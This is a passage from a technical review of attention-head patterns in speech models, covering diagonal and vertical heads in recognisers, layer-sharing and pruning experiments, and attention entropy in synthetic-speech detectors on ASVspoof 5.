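| Removing global or vertical heads | Slight decline, with occasional gains | Slight decline, with occasional gains |
| Removing diagonal heads | Falls far below the accuracy with no heads | Falls far below the accuracy with no heads |

Diagonal heads were the most important in both languages, as they were in Mockingjay. A model with only global and vertical heads did worse than one with no attention. This new finding fits the suspicion of Yang and colleagues that distant sounds blur local detail. Gopinath and Rodriguez conclude that the heads depend on each other.

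As in Mockingjay, accuracy recovered slightly towards the end of the diagonal order. Gopinath and Rodriguez suggest a similar reason, that the lower-ranked diagonal heads also contained enough global and vertical attention to reduce accuracy.

They also suggest that the Turkish model's lower accuracy may be partly due to its having fewer global heads. Their own pruning results make this unlikely, since removing global heads had little effect. The labels or the audio seem a more likely cause, because attention raises accuracy by about 32 percentage points in English but only about 5 in Turkish, and no model reached 50% on Turkish, whichever language it was trained on.

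The Turkish phoneme labels are a likely cause. Gopinath and Rodriguez produced them with software that matches a transcript to the audio, and they found small errors at the beginnings and ends of phonemes. With a new frame every 10 milliseconds, a boundary that is off by 30 milliseconds mislabels three frames. Gopinath and Rodriguez suspect that about 50% may be close to the best possible accuracy on these labels.

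Noisy labels also make it difficult to measure how much the training language matters:

| Model trained on | Accuracy on English phonemes | Accuracy on Turkish phonemes |
|---|---|---|
| English, 960 hours | 72.9% | 48.6% |
| English, 100 hours | 71.5% | 49.3% |
| Turkish, 108 hours | 47.5% | 49.9% |

Gopinath and Rodriguez take the large gap on English phonemes as evidence that the models learn language-specific information. But the classifiers were trained and tested on recordings from the models' original training data, so the English models had already been trained on the English test recordings, without phoneme labels, while the Turkish model had not. The English models were also trained on audiobooks and the Turkish model on short read sentences, so differences in recording style could also contribute to the gap. A model trained on English Common Voice would separate the effect of the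 language from the effect of the dataset.

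## Diagonal layers and vertical columns in speech recognisers

Mockingjay and TERA learned from audio without transcripts, and both depended most on their diagonal heads. Early work on speech recognisers, which learn to turn audio into text, seemed to contradict this. Zhang, Loweimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Usefulness of Self-Attention for Automatic Speech Recognition with Transformers*, found that attention was unnecessary in the layers where it was most diagonal.

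Their recogniser has an encoder that processes the audio and a decoder that produces the text. The encoder has 12 layers with four heads each. They trained separate models on 81 hours of read speech from Wall Street Journal and 260 hours of telephone calls from Switchboard.

### A diagonality score from 0 to 1

The team first scores each row of an attention map for its centrality. For position i,

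C_i = 1 − (Σ_j a_ij |i − j|) / (largest distance from i to any position)

The sum is the average distance at which position i attends, which D also uses. In the four-position map from the first section, position 3 attends 0.9 steps away on average. Position 1 is farthest from it, at two steps, so its centrality is 1 − 0.9/2 = 0.55. The other rows have centralities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The map's diagonality is the average of all four, 0.66.

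*Branchformer* later adopted this score, as did Lin and colleagues. It is 1 if every position attends only to itself and 0 if every position attends only to the farthest one, but values in between are harder to interpret. A long flat map scores about 0.56. A map with a single column scores about 0.31 if the column is at the edge and 0.69 if it is in the centre, so a head with a score of 0.65 could be weakly diagonal or strongly vertical.

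In the Wall Street Journal model, diagonality rose from the bottom of the encoder to the top, though not at every step:

| Layer | Average of the four heads | Highest head | Lowest head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (top) | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 11 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1 (bottom) | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

Layer 1's average score is close to the value for a flat map. Layer 6 has almost the same average as layer 11, but two of its heads are almost purely diagonal and the other two score low. Layer 12 is the only layer in which all four heads score above 0.9.

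### Training without attention in the top layers

Each encoder layer has two parts, the attention heads and a feed-forward network that processes every position separately. Zhang and colleagues removed the attention from the top layers, kept the feed-forward networks and trained each model from scratch. They measured the percentage of wrong characters on the Wall Street Journal recordings and of wrong words on two sets of telephone calls:

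| Encoder | Wall Street Journal, character error | Switchboard, word error | CallHome, word error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers with attention | 3.5% | 9.0% | 18.1% |
| 11 with attention, 1 without | 3.4% | 9.0% | 17.8% |
| 10 with attention, 2 without | 3.6% | 8.9% | 17.6% |
| 9 with attention, 3 without | 3.8% | 9.5% | 18.5% |
| 10 with attention, none above | 4.0% | 9.2% | 18.4% |

The first three rows show that the top two layers can do without attention, although differences of 0.1 points are too small to show that removing it improves a model. In the last row, which serves as a control, deleting both layers entirely raised the error on all three tests compared with keeping their feed-forward networks, so those networks did useful work.

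Errors rose once layer 10, the third from the top, also lost its attention. Zhang and colleagues connect this to the layer's lower diagonality. They suggest choosing layers by score instead of position, for example removing attention from layers 7, 8, 11 and 12 and keeping it in 9 and 10. They did not test this, and the outcome is hard to predict because the average scores differ so little (0.84 for layers 7 and 8, 0.80 for layer 10).

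### How a diagonal head can do almost nothing

A pure diagonal head moves no information between positions, and one that also puts a little weight on nearby positions moves little. Suppose the values are 10, 20, 30 and 40, as in the first section, and each position puts 90% of its weight on itself and 10% on the next position, except the last, which attends only to itself. The outputs are then 11, 21, 31 and 40.

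Such a head can still transform each position's vector through its value and output matrices. But the feed-forward network in the same layer does this too, and the residual connection carries the original vector forward. If the model trains without the head, the feed-forward network can learn to make up for it. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a feed-forward layer as an attention layer whose map is the identity.

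One proposed explanation for the pattern is that context builds up across layers. Each layer mixes information from the layer below, so after ten layers a position may already contain all the relevant information from the rest of the recording. Attending to other positions would then be unnecessary in the top layers.

A head can have a high diagonality score without being of this kind. In an input of 200 positions, a head that always attends five positions back scores about 0.97, even though every position receives another position's value. The shifted diagonals in Mockingjay would score highly for the same reason. The attention maps from the recogniser's top layer do support the identity explanation. In the recording that Zhang and colleagues plotted, two of that layer's four heads put nearly all their weight on the main diagonal.

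### Phonetic and linguistic layers

*Understanding the Role of Self Attention for Efficient Speech Recognition* (Shim, Choi and Sung, 2022) divides the layers into two kinds, whereas Zhang and colleagues saw a gradual rise. The model studied was a Conformer with 16 layers of four heads each, trained on 960 hours of audiobooks. Each Conformer layer also contains a convolution.

Their measure is cumulative attention diagonality, or CAD. It asks how much attention falls within a band around the diagonal, and averages the answer over all widths of the band:

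CAD = ∫₀¹ (share of attention at distances up to r(T − 1)) dr

In the four-position map, 45% of the attention is at distance 0, 77.5% is within one step and 95% is within two. Each of these shares applies to a third of the range of r, so CAD is their average, 0.725. CAD also equals 1 minus the ratio of the average distance (0.825 steps) to the largest possible distance (3 steps). For long inputs CAD is therefore almost exactly 1 + D, and on recordings of equal length it ranks heads in the same order as D. A long flat map has a CAD of 0.67, so CAD values are not comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues.

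CAD changed clearly between the lower eight layers and the upper eight. Shim and colleagues say the lower layers perform phonetic localisation, in which heads attend to similar sounds anywhere in the recording, for example from "s" to "z". The upper layers perform what they call linguistic localisation, collecting nearby frames to produce text.

To measure this, the team calculated how much attention each phoneme gives to every other phoneme, on a scale where a head that spread its attention evenly would score 1. When a frame attends to its own phoneme, their maps count only attention to other occurrences of that phoneme, unlike the relation maps for Turkish and English. In "pulun", for example, they would count attention from one "u" to the other but not attention within either "u". In the lower layers, phonemes still attended strongly to other occurrences of themselves. Related consonants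 also attended to each other, such as "b" and "p", "g" and "k", or "m" and "n".

A simple classifier then predicted the phoneme in each frame from each layer's output. Its accuracy rose from 53.8% before the first layer to 81.7% after the eighth, and fell in the upper layers. Shim and colleagues infer that the lower layers make different pronunciations of a sound more alike, and that the upper layers turn the result into text.

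The rise in accuracy can't be credited to attention alone, because the Conformer also has convolutions that span 31 positions, or about 1.2 seconds. Shim and colleagues correctly argue that this is too short to gather information from the whole recording, but it covers around 15 phonemes of average length. Convolutions of that width could improve phoneme recognition considerably without information from distant sounds.

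Shim and colleagues also criticise the three types, saying that Yang and colleagues found attention patterns "without an explanation on how phonetic feature extraction is achieved". The objection is fair for the lower layers of the Conformer. None of the three types describes a head that links similar sounds across a recording, like the matching head in the earlier example. But the phoneme measure also describes only where heads attend, and showing that the model needs these links would require changing them.

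### Sharing one attention map between layers

Shim and colleagues made such a change by letting several consecutive layers share one attention map. The first layer in a group computes the map, and the others apply it to their own values. Those layers no longer need queries and keys, so the team enlarged their value vectors to keep the model's size about the same. They trained every version from scratch and tested it on the harder part of LibriSpeech, the audiobook collection:

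| Groups of layers, from bottom to top | Different attention maps | Word error, test-other |
|---|---|---|
| 16 separate layers | 64 | 8.4% |
| 4 + 4 + 4 + 4, eight heads each | 32 | 8.1% |
| 4 + 4 + 8, four heads each | 12 | 8.2% |
| 8 + 4 + 4, four heads each | 12 | 8.6% |
| 8 + 8, four heads each | 8 | 8.7% |

The third and fourth rows have equal numbers of maps. Sharing one set across the upper eight layers did not raise the error, but sharing one set across the lower eight raised it slightly. This supports the view that the lower layers need more varied attention patterns. The version with four groups of eight heads processed a 30-second recording almost twice as fast as the original and took a third less time to train.

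However, the upper heads were not all redundant. In a version with four groups of four layers, reducing the upper two groups from four heads to two raised the error from 8.2% to 8.5%, while increasing them to eight lowered it to 8.1%. A Conformer's upper layers can share attention maps, but they seem to benefit from having several.

### Vertical columns as a fault

Chen and Asgari saw vertical columns alongside a diagonal in layers 6 to 11 of wav2vec 2.0 and concluded that the columns were a fault. Layers 2 to 5 and 12 looked simply diagonal, and layer 1 combined a clear diagonal with nearly flat attention.

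They gave three reasons for their diagnosis. Links between similar sounds should produce patches in the map, but most frames were far from the few "popular" ones. Links in meaning could not explain the columns either, because the words in a sentence are unlikely to all depend on the same few words. Finally, because the popular frames received attention from every position, their keys had to be unusually large, which could be a sign of overfitting.

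To test the idea, they trained new models in which some layers could attend at most 30 positions away, or 0.6 seconds. All the models used the same 100 hours of speech. The table gives word error rates without a language model, and with a simple one that helped choose among up to 1,500 candidate transcripts at a time:

| Layers limited to nearby attention | Clean speech, no language model | Harder speech, no language model | Clean speech, with language model | Harder speech, with language model |
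|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.94% | 42.66% | 8.33% | 24.82% |
| 6–11 | 19.22% | 39.69% | 7.90% | 27.15% |
| 2–5 | 24.06% | 43.73% | 9.34% | 29.46% |
| 2–12 | 19.10% | 40.54% | 7.49% | 25.41% |

Limiting layers 6 to 11 reduced errors on clean speech by almost five points without a language model. With the language model, the reduction was only 0.4 points, and errors on harder speech rose by 2.3 points. If columns were purely a fault, removing them should not make recognition of harder speech worse.

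Limiting layers 2 to 5, which already looked diagonal, brought no improvement. Chen and Asgari take this as evidence that the gain came from removing the columns. But the limit also removes every other kind of distant attention, and it may help a model with little training data by giving it fewer patterns to learn. Blocking only the popular frames would have tested their explanation more directly. With a language model, limiting layers 2 to 5 alone made results worse, yet limiting layers 2 to 12 gave better results than limiting layers 6 to 11. Since the paper reports one result per setting, chance differences between training runs may explain part of this inconsistency.

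The diagnosis relied on attention maps averaged over all the heads in a layer. If half the heads have a pure diagonal and the other half a single column, the average shows both lines at half strength, as it would if every head had both. The limit then applied to every head in the layer, whatever its shape. The inspected model was also trained on 960 hours of speech, so the models trained on 100 hours may not have had the same columns.

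### Columns that carry little

A less damaging explanation is that columns come from heads that have little to contribute for a given input, like the BERT heads that attend to the separator token. Each row of attention weights must sum to 1, so a head can't attend to nothing, but it can attend to a position whose value vector is small. *Outlier Reduction with Gated Attention for Improved Post-training Quantization* (2024) describes this in Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. One decoder head puts most of its weight on a special token with small values, so its output has little effect. The same pattern occurs across the decoder's layers.

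That example comes from the decoder, which handles text. In the encoder, silence may serve the same purpose. Shim and colleagues removed silent frames and rescaled the remaining weights before their phoneme analysis, because these frames sometimes took up so much attention in both phonetic and linguistic heads. They compare this attention to silence with the attention BERT gives its special tokens, but do not establish how much the silent frames contribute to the output.

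*Silence is Sweeter Than Speech* (2022) is about how self-supervised speech models store speaker information in silent frames. Attention columns on those frames could then also pass on information about the voice, which would fit the finding that Mockingjay's vertical heads helped to identify speakers.

Some later designs preserve columns deliberately. *XLSR-Transducer* (2024) describes a live speech recogniser that processes audio in chunks. While transcribing, each frame can attend to its own chunk, some earlier chunks and the first few frames of the recording. The idea of keeping the first frames available comes from language models, where the first tokens attract much of the attention. These tokens also bias heads towards short-range links, according to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026).

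### How much context speech models use

Attention maps show how far a head attends, but not how much distant audio affects the model's output. Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2025), in *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models*, measured this effect by removing the audio outside a window around each frame and checking how much the output for that frame changed. In HuBERT, a model similar to wav2vec 2.0, audio more than about two seconds away on either side made little difference.

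They also calculated how strongly a tiny change in each input frame would affect each output frame. In HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, the influence of surrounding frames grew from layer 1 to layer 7 and then levelled off. This fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation that lower layers collect the context and upper layers add little to it.

This result also makes the columns in wav2vec 2.0 look less important, because if heads drew heavily on a few distant frames, the output should have depended on those frames. But the evidence is indirect, because the test that cut away distant audio used HuBERT, and a head that could no longer attend to its usual silent frame could have attended to another one inside the window.

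Meng and colleagues ran HuBERT on live speech without retraining it. A classifier's phoneme error rose from 11.9% to 12.5% with the full history but only 0.4 seconds of future audio, and to 13.7% with only two seconds of history.

Engineers now often build such limits into recognisers. *Moonshine v2* (2026) describes encoders in which each frame attends only to nearby frames. The computation needed for attention then grows in proportion to the recording's length instead of its square, and transcription can begin before the speaker has finished. *WhisperKit* (2025) fine-tunes Whisper's encoder with block-diagonal masks, although its blocks are far longer than a phoneme. According to *Segmental Attention Decoding With Long Form Acoustic Encodings* (2025), limited context also suits long recordings, because unrestricted attention works poorly on recordings whose lengths differ from those in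 training.

Local attention also appears in models trained on languages other than English. *Towards Building ASR Systems for the Next Billion Users* (2021) reports that heads often attended within small windows in models trained on 40 Indian languages.

A model with local attention can still spread information some distance. Cho, Choi and Kim (2026) note in *Stride-k Subsampling* that earlier studies found a diagonal band in Whisper's encoder. They found that the similarity between the encoder's outputs fell sharply over the first two steps and then nearly levelled off. If attention mixed only immediate neighbours, similarity should fall steadily with distance, so they conclude that attention spreads shared information over a wider neighbourhood. Removing every second output position from the largest Whisper model did not increase errors on clean speech (4.30% of words, compared with 4.31%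 with every position kept).

### Exceptions to the upward trend

Later studies do not always find broad attention in the lower layers and local attention in the upper layers. *On the Locality of Attention in Direct Speech Translation* (2022) adapted CAD to measure how much each position contributes to the output, instead of using attention weights alone. In a speech translation model, contributions were spread widely in the first layers and came from nearby positions in layers 4 to 6. Layers 11 and 12 used wider context again, in patterns that matched whole words.

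How diagonal the attention is also depends on the rest of the architecture. In *Branchformer*, each layer has one branch for attention and another for local mixing, and the model learns how much to rely on each. Its attention was less diagonal than an ordinary transformer's, presumably because the local branch already handled nearby frames. The last few layers relied mainly on the local branch, so the top of the encoder still processed speech locally, but mostly without attention.

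Two systems that decode speech from brain recordings differ in which encoder layers attend locally. In *Decoding the decoder* (2026), the early layers attend broadly and the later layers' attention forms clear diagonals and blocks, as in the recogniser of Zhang and colleagues. In *BrainWhisperer*, Boccato, Olak and Ferrante (2026) adapted Whisper to brain signals and got better results when they restricted attention in the first three of its six encoder layers to nearby positions. They chose those layers because earlier work had found that Whisper's early layers respond to phonemes and use local context.

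The clearest counterexample to the idea that top layers are replaceable comes from wav2vec 2.0. *Learnable Pulse Accumulation for On-Device Speech Recognition* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes replacing the attention in a version already trained to transcribe speech, one layer at a time, with a method that needs less computation and averages values over learned windows. The model was trained further after each replacement. The top layer was the hardest to imitate, with about 60 times the error of the bottom layer, which was the easiest. That error depends partly on the size of each layer's output, so the ratio may exaggerate the difference. Replacing eight of the twelve layers, starting with the easiest, raised the word error rate on clean speech from 3.37% to 10.61%, and replacing a tenth layer after the ninth added at least 13 percentage points.

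Chen and Asgari had classified the top layer as diagonal. They examined the model before it was trained to transcribe, so its attention may have changed since. Even so, a layer with a diagonal average attention map is not necessarily easy to replace.

### Why diagonal heads can be both vital and replaceable

Yang and colleagues saw a large loss after switching off 24 of Mockingjay's 144 heads in order of D. Zhang and colleagues saw almost none after removing the top two of twelve layers. Both experiments removed a sixth of the model's heads, so the amount removed does not explain the difference. (The selection was not quite the same, since the top two layers did not contain all of the recogniser's most diagonal heads.)

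One reason is that Mockingjay had already finished training, while the recogniser trained without the missing attention from the start. Dkhissi, Vielzeuf and colleagues (2026), in *Do we really need Self-Attention for Streaming Automatic Speech Recognition?*, provide both kinds of test for one design. Their Conformer transcribes live speech in separate chunks of 1.28 seconds, or 32 positions, and its average attention maps are diagonal in every layer. They first limited attention to a narrow band in the finished model, then trained new models with no attention at all:

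| Version | Trained in this form | Word error, clean speech | Word error, harder speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | Yes | 3.36% | 8.91% |
| At most 3 positions away | No | 3.84% | 9.96% |
| At most 2 positions away | No | 4.17% | 10.81% |
| No attention | Yes | 3.62% | 9.62% |
| No attention, other parts enlarged | Yes | 3.52% | 9.18% |

Narrowing the finished model's attention did more damage than training a model without attention. The narrowing test rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, unlike the similar experiment on Mockingjay, so the damage doesn't come simply from shrinking the heads' output. A model trained without attention can learn to get the same information elsewhere, while a finished model already relies on what its heads supply. In this Conformer, the convolutions are an obvious substitute because they span 31 of the 32 positions in a chunk. Dkhissi and colleagues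 therefore show that attention can be replaced when something else mixes the frames, but they don't show that the model can work without mixing.

This also explains how switching off a head that moves no information between positions can do harm. Even a pure diagonal head adds a transformed copy of each position's vector, and later layers were trained with that copy present. Setting the head's weights to 0 removes it. Zhang and colleagues kept a feed-forward network in each altered layer and let the whole model adapt. Lin and colleagues' MelHuBERT experiments fall in between, since they replaced diagonal heads in a trained model but then retrained it.

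The training goal is another reason, because it affects what diagonal heads do. Mockingjay is trained to fill gaps in the audio, and its diagonal heads often bring in information from one side of the current position. A recogniser's top layers produce text from positions that already contain plenty of context, so a diagonal head there can attend mostly to its own position. Both kinds get a high D, but only the second is close to an identity mapping.

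A different goal can make upper-layer attention essential again. In *Aligner-Encoders*, Stooke, Prabhavalkar and colleagues (2025) trained a recogniser whose decoder reads the encoder's output from the beginning and produces one piece of text per position. Speech takes up many more positions than its transcript, so the encoder has to move the information for each piece of text towards the front. One layer's attention weights clearly show this movement, which a layer limited to its own position could not perform.

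## Attention entropy and head removal in detectors of synthetic speech

Speech models can also help detect synthetic speech. Mallat, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *A Head-Level Investigative Study of Self-Supervised Backbones for Synthetic Speech Detection*, cite the global, vertical and diagonal types but do not assign them to heads. They separately measure the entropy of each head's attention and how removing a head affects detection.

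### Detectors built on frozen models

The study uses the base versions of WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, each with 144 attention heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. The weights of both models are frozen. For each layer, a linear probe, which is a small classifier, is trained to average the layer's output over all frames and convert this average into a score for how synthetic the recording seems.

Any threshold on that score can produce two kinds of error, rejecting real speech and accepting synthetic speech. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. At that threshold, a detector with an EER of 5% misjudges 5% of real recordings and 5% of synthetic ones.

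The recordings come from an English collection that Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) describe in *ASVspoof 5*. It contains 32 "attacks", which are different ways of producing synthetic speech. Its three parts have no speakers or attacks in common:

| Part | Attacks | Use in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A01–A08 | Training the probes |
| Development | A09–A16 | Choosing a layer, ranking its heads and measuring the effect of removing them |
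| Evaluation | A17–A32 | One final check of the heads' roles |

The lowest development errors were 5.4% for layer 7 of WavLM and 6.4% for layer 5 of wav2vec 2.0. The removal experiments cover only these two layers, or 12 heads per model.

To avoid choosing heads that happened to do well on one sample, Mallat and colleagues rank the heads on one set of development recordings and measure the error on two others. However, all three sets contain the same eight attacks. (The paper describes 2,000 real recordings and 2,000 per attack, for a total of 5,200. That total would fit 400 per attack.)

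### Detector heads and interfering heads

The team removes a head by setting its part of the layer's output matrix to zero, which has the same effect as setting its attention weights to zero. In WavLM, removing head 8 raised the EER by 1.5 percentage points, removing head 0 raised it by 1.4, and removing head 6 raised it by 1.2. Most other heads made little difference when removed. Removing some heads lowered the error. The paper calls these interfering heads, and it calls the heads that the probe needs detector heads.

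The team then kept only the highest-ranked heads in each layer, without retraining the probe:

| Model | Heads kept | EER with all 12 heads | EER after removal | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM, layer 7 | 9 | 5.66% | 4.92% | 13% |
| wav2vec 2.0, layer 5 | 8 | 6.85% | 5.31% | 22% |

The errors with all heads are about 0.3 and 0.5 points higher than those from the choice of layer, probably because the recordings differ. The improvements of 0.74 and 1.54 points are larger than these differences and are concentrated on the three attacks hardest to detect: a system that joins snippets of recorded speech (A12), a voice converter (A13) and the speech synthesiser Tacotron 2 (A11).

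A head can interfere because the probe learned how to use it from only eight attacks. Suppose a score is the sum of contributions from two heads:

| Recording | Head A | Head B | Both heads | Head A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Synthetic, attack seen in training | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Synthetic, new attack | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

Both heads help on the attack from training. On the new attack, head B cancels out the evidence from head A, so removing B restores detection. The study's results fit this explanation, since on the training attacks the probe made almost no errors and removing any single head had almost no effect. "Interfering" therefore describes how a head works with a particular probe and set of attacks. A probe trained on more attacks might make good use of the same head.

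The heads played the same roles on the evaluation attacks. Removing WavLM's heads 0 and 8 raised the average error by 2.1 to 2.6 points, compared with about 1.0 to 1.4 on the development attacks. In wav2vec 2.0, removing interfering heads lowered the average error by 2 to 3 points. But seven of the 16 evaluation attacks listed by Wang and colleagues are not entirely new, because they build on development attacks. A20, for example, is A12 with a filter designed to fool detectors. The reductions of 13% and 22% apply only to the development attacks, because the paper does not report results for the combined removal on the evaluation set.

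Whether a head is zeroed or replaced with its average output probably matters less here than in the BERT test by Guan and colleagues. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes using the average as an alternative that reduces the risk of activations that never occur in normal use. If the path from the head to the probe were linear, switching methods would shift every recording's score by the same amount. The threshold would shift equally, leaving the EER unchanged. Because the path includes a feed-forward network and normalisation steps, the EERs match only approximately.

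### More focused attention on synthetic speech

Mallat and colleagues average the entropy of a head's rows for each recording. This average is G for a single recording, measured in bits because the logarithm has base 2. They cut the recordings to four seconds, or 199 frames, so the maximum entropy is 7.64 bits. The fixed length avoids the problem that complicated the comparison of English and Turkish, although they do not explain how they treat shorter recordings.

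Attention entropy was lower for synthetic speech than for real speech, meaning that attention was concentrated on fewer frames. The difference varied by layer and reached 0.15 bits in WavLM and 0.20 bits in wav2vec 2.0, about 2 to 3% of the maximum entropy. If a head spread its attention evenly over 60 frames of real speech, differences of this size would correspond to about 54 frames of synthetic speech in WavLM and 52 in wav2vec 2.0.

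The difference was statistically significant for 130 of WavLM's 144 heads and 132 of wav2vec 2.0's, after correcting for multiple tests. With thousands of recordings, even tiny differences can be significant, so these counts show that the effect is widespread but not that it is large. Head types depend on rank, so they would stay the same if a change like this affected all heads equally.

The team suggests that synthesis leaves audible faults in a few frames and that heads focus on those frames. This is plausible, but the team did not test whether the frames that gain attention contain faults. Evidence from other detectors is mixed. In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) studied three detectors based on WavLM, this time fine-tuned for the task. They traced each detector's score to particular moments in 100 recordings from ASVspoof 5.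 One detector relied on short stretches within speech sounds, while the other two usually relied on evidence spread across the recording.

Silence could also contribute to the entropy gap. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, found that real and synthetic recordings in the ASVspoof 5 training set differ in their silences and loudness. The ASVspoof 5 organisers trimmed silence from the start and end of the evaluation recordings, but Mallat and colleagues measured entropy only on the training and development sets. Mallat and colleagues also found almost no correlation between a frame's energy and the attention it received from the best detector heads. Those heads are therefore unlikely to simply favour loud or silent frames, but the finding does not cover all 144 heads.

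A direct test would be to trim the silence and measure the entropy again. Elabid and Arar (2026) ran a similar test on layer probes in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, using WavLM and the older ASVspoof 2019 collection, in which real recordings have longer silences at both ends. Trimming raised the error at every layer and partly changed the layer ranking. The head removal results are less open to this objection, because the heads kept their roles on the trimmed evaluation set.

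### Detection from entropy alone

Each recording produces 144 entropy values, one per head. Mallat and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these numbers alone:

| Input and test | WavLM EER | wav2vec 2.0 EER |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the best layer, tested on development attacks | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| 144 entropies, tested on development attacks | 5.95% | 9.69% |
| 144 entropies, trained on seven development attacks and tested on the eighth (average) | 2.98% | 3.49% |

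The classifiers in the first two rows were trained on the training attacks, so all eight development attacks are new to them. The third test is easier because the classifier learns from attacks of the same generation as the one it has to detect.

The WavLM result shows that entropy contains a lot of information about whether speech is synthetic. But the entropies come from all 12 layers, while the probe uses only the average output of one. *Interpreting SSL Representations for Spoof Detection* (Mallat, Panariello and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of WavLM on the same collection, used a stronger probe that also received the standard deviation of each output over time. With that probe, the best layer had a development error of 3.33%, well below the 5.95% from entropy.

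Other features of attention maps can also be used to detect synthetic speech. *Topological Data Analysis for Speech Processing* (Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2022) describes each attention map of the speech model HuBERT with six numbers, such as the average weight along its longest diagonals. A classifier using these numbers had an EER of 2.1% on ASVspoof 2019, compared with 1.5% for one using the averaged outputs of all layers. Some single heads separated one synthesiser from real speech almost perfectly, but the best head varied by synthesiser. Silence may have helped here too, since Elabid and Arar got an EER of 18.8% on ASVspoof 2019 from silence features alone.

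*Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) also uses entropy, but to detect when a speech language model produces text that the audio does not support. Two of its four measures are entropies, one for attention to the audio and one for attention to the text.

### Using entropy to choose a layer

The entropy gap was largest in layer 7 of WavLM and layer 5 of wav2vec 2.0, the same layers identified with the probes. This was true for both the training and development attacks. Across all layers, larger gaps went with lower probe errors, with rank correlations of −0.87 and −0.76. Mallat and colleagues therefore propose using entropy to find the most useful layer without training probes, though this still requires recordings labelled as real or synthetic.

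Which layer is best depends on the probe and the data, however:

| Study of WavLM | Data and method | Most useful layers |
|---|---|---|
| Head-level study | ASVspoof 5, average output | 7 |
| Earlier study by the same team | ASVspoof 5, average and standard deviation | 11 |
| Elabid and Arar | ASVspoof 2019, untrimmed, small neural network | 5 |

El Kheir, Samih and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Layer-wise Analysis of SSL Models for Audio Deepfake Detection*, let a classifier learn how much weight to give each layer. For WavLM and two similar models, the first six layers generally received the most weight across several languages and types of synthetic audio. The entropy gap on ASVspoof 5 has only one peak per model, so it can't identify both layer 7 and layer 11 as the best. That peak matched the best layer for a linear probe on averaged output, but it may not match the best layer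 for another detector.

### Entropy and the effect of removal

The head-level study does not test whether detector heads tend to be global, vertical or diagonal. It also does not test whether a head's entropy, or the size of its entropy gap, predicts the effect of removing the head. Entropy and removal effects are available for only 12 heads in each model, so a rank correlation would have to exceed about 0.59 to be significant at the 5% level. Removing heads in every layer would allow a much better test.

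Results from other models suggest that entropy would be an unreliable guide on its own but can be useful alongside a measure of a head's effect. In the table model studied by Gupta and colleagues, two first-layer heads were equally sharp, but only one mattered much when removed, and the same was true on a second task. Choi, Son and colleagues (2025) point out in *Entropy Meets Importance* that heads with very different attention patterns can get similar scores on a standard measure of importance, which estimates how much masking a head would change the model's loss. When they combined that measure with entropy to decide which heads to prune, the pruned models performed up to 15.2% better than with the importance measure alone.

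### What a classifier can read from a single head

Mallat and colleagues also trained a classifier on the time-averaged output of each of the 12 heads in WavLM's layer 7. The classifiers were 76 to 82% accurate at identifying which of the eight development attacks had produced a recording, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Yet removing different heads had very different effects. The researchers conclude that the heads differ in function rather than in the information they carry.

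The attention formula helps to explain why every head carries this information. A head's output, averaged over time, is the sum of the value vectors, each weighted by its position's share of the total attention. In the four-position example from the first section, the outputs of the flat head and the pure diagonal head both average 25. A classifier that receives only the average can't distinguish a global head from a diagonal one if their values are the same. Either head can pass on traces of the synthesiser that run through the whole recording.

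The heads differed more when the task was to tell real speech from synthetic speech. Error rates for single heads ranged from 11.3% to 26.2%, and heads 0 and 8, two of the most damaging to remove, were among the best at 11.3 to 11.7%. What a classifier can read from a head is therefore at least partly related to the head's role. But a classifier could identify the attack from every head, so success at that task revealed little about whether a head helped the detector.

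*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the same kind of mismatch in image models that count objects. In the final layer, a classifier could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but changing those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, changing them did affect the answer, although a classifier could recover little about the count.

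A head's role can also vary between attacks. Removing head 5 from WavLM's layer 7 improved detection of most development attacks but made Tacotron 2 harder to detect. Five of the layer's 12 heads had mixed effects, as did all four interfering heads in wav2vec 2.0. Head 8 helped detect every attack.

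## Near-looking and far-looking heads in language models

Unlike most of the speech models in the previous sections, most language models have a causal mask, so a token cannot attend to later ones. Researchers often sort these models' heads only by how far back they attend on average, and call the heads with the longest distances global. Many of those heads are not flat, and the mask helps explain why.

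### What the causal mask does to the scores

Take a head that spreads its attention as evenly as the mask allows. Its scores follow directly from the definitions of G, V and D (the calculation does not come from a published study). For a long input of T tokens they are

G ≈ ln T − 1

V ≈ −ln T + 0.42

D ≈ −1/4

Row i has i visible positions, so its entropy is ln i, which averages about ln T − 1 over all T rows. For V, position k receives a weight of 1/i from each row i ≥ k. Its share of all attention is about ln(T/k)/T, which is larger for early positions because more rows attend to them. The entropy of these shares is about ln T − 0.42. For D, row i attends (i − 1)/2 steps back on average, and the average over all rows is about a quarter of the input length.

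The table compares this head with four others on an input of 1,000 tokens:

| Head | G | V | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, no mask | 6.91 | −6.91 | −0.33 |
| Flat, causal mask | 5.91 | −6.49 | −0.25 |
| Causal, all weight on the first token | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Causal, 80% on the first token, 20% on the current one | 0.50 | −1.88 | −0.40 |
| Causal, all weight on the previous token | 0 | −6.91 | −0.001 |

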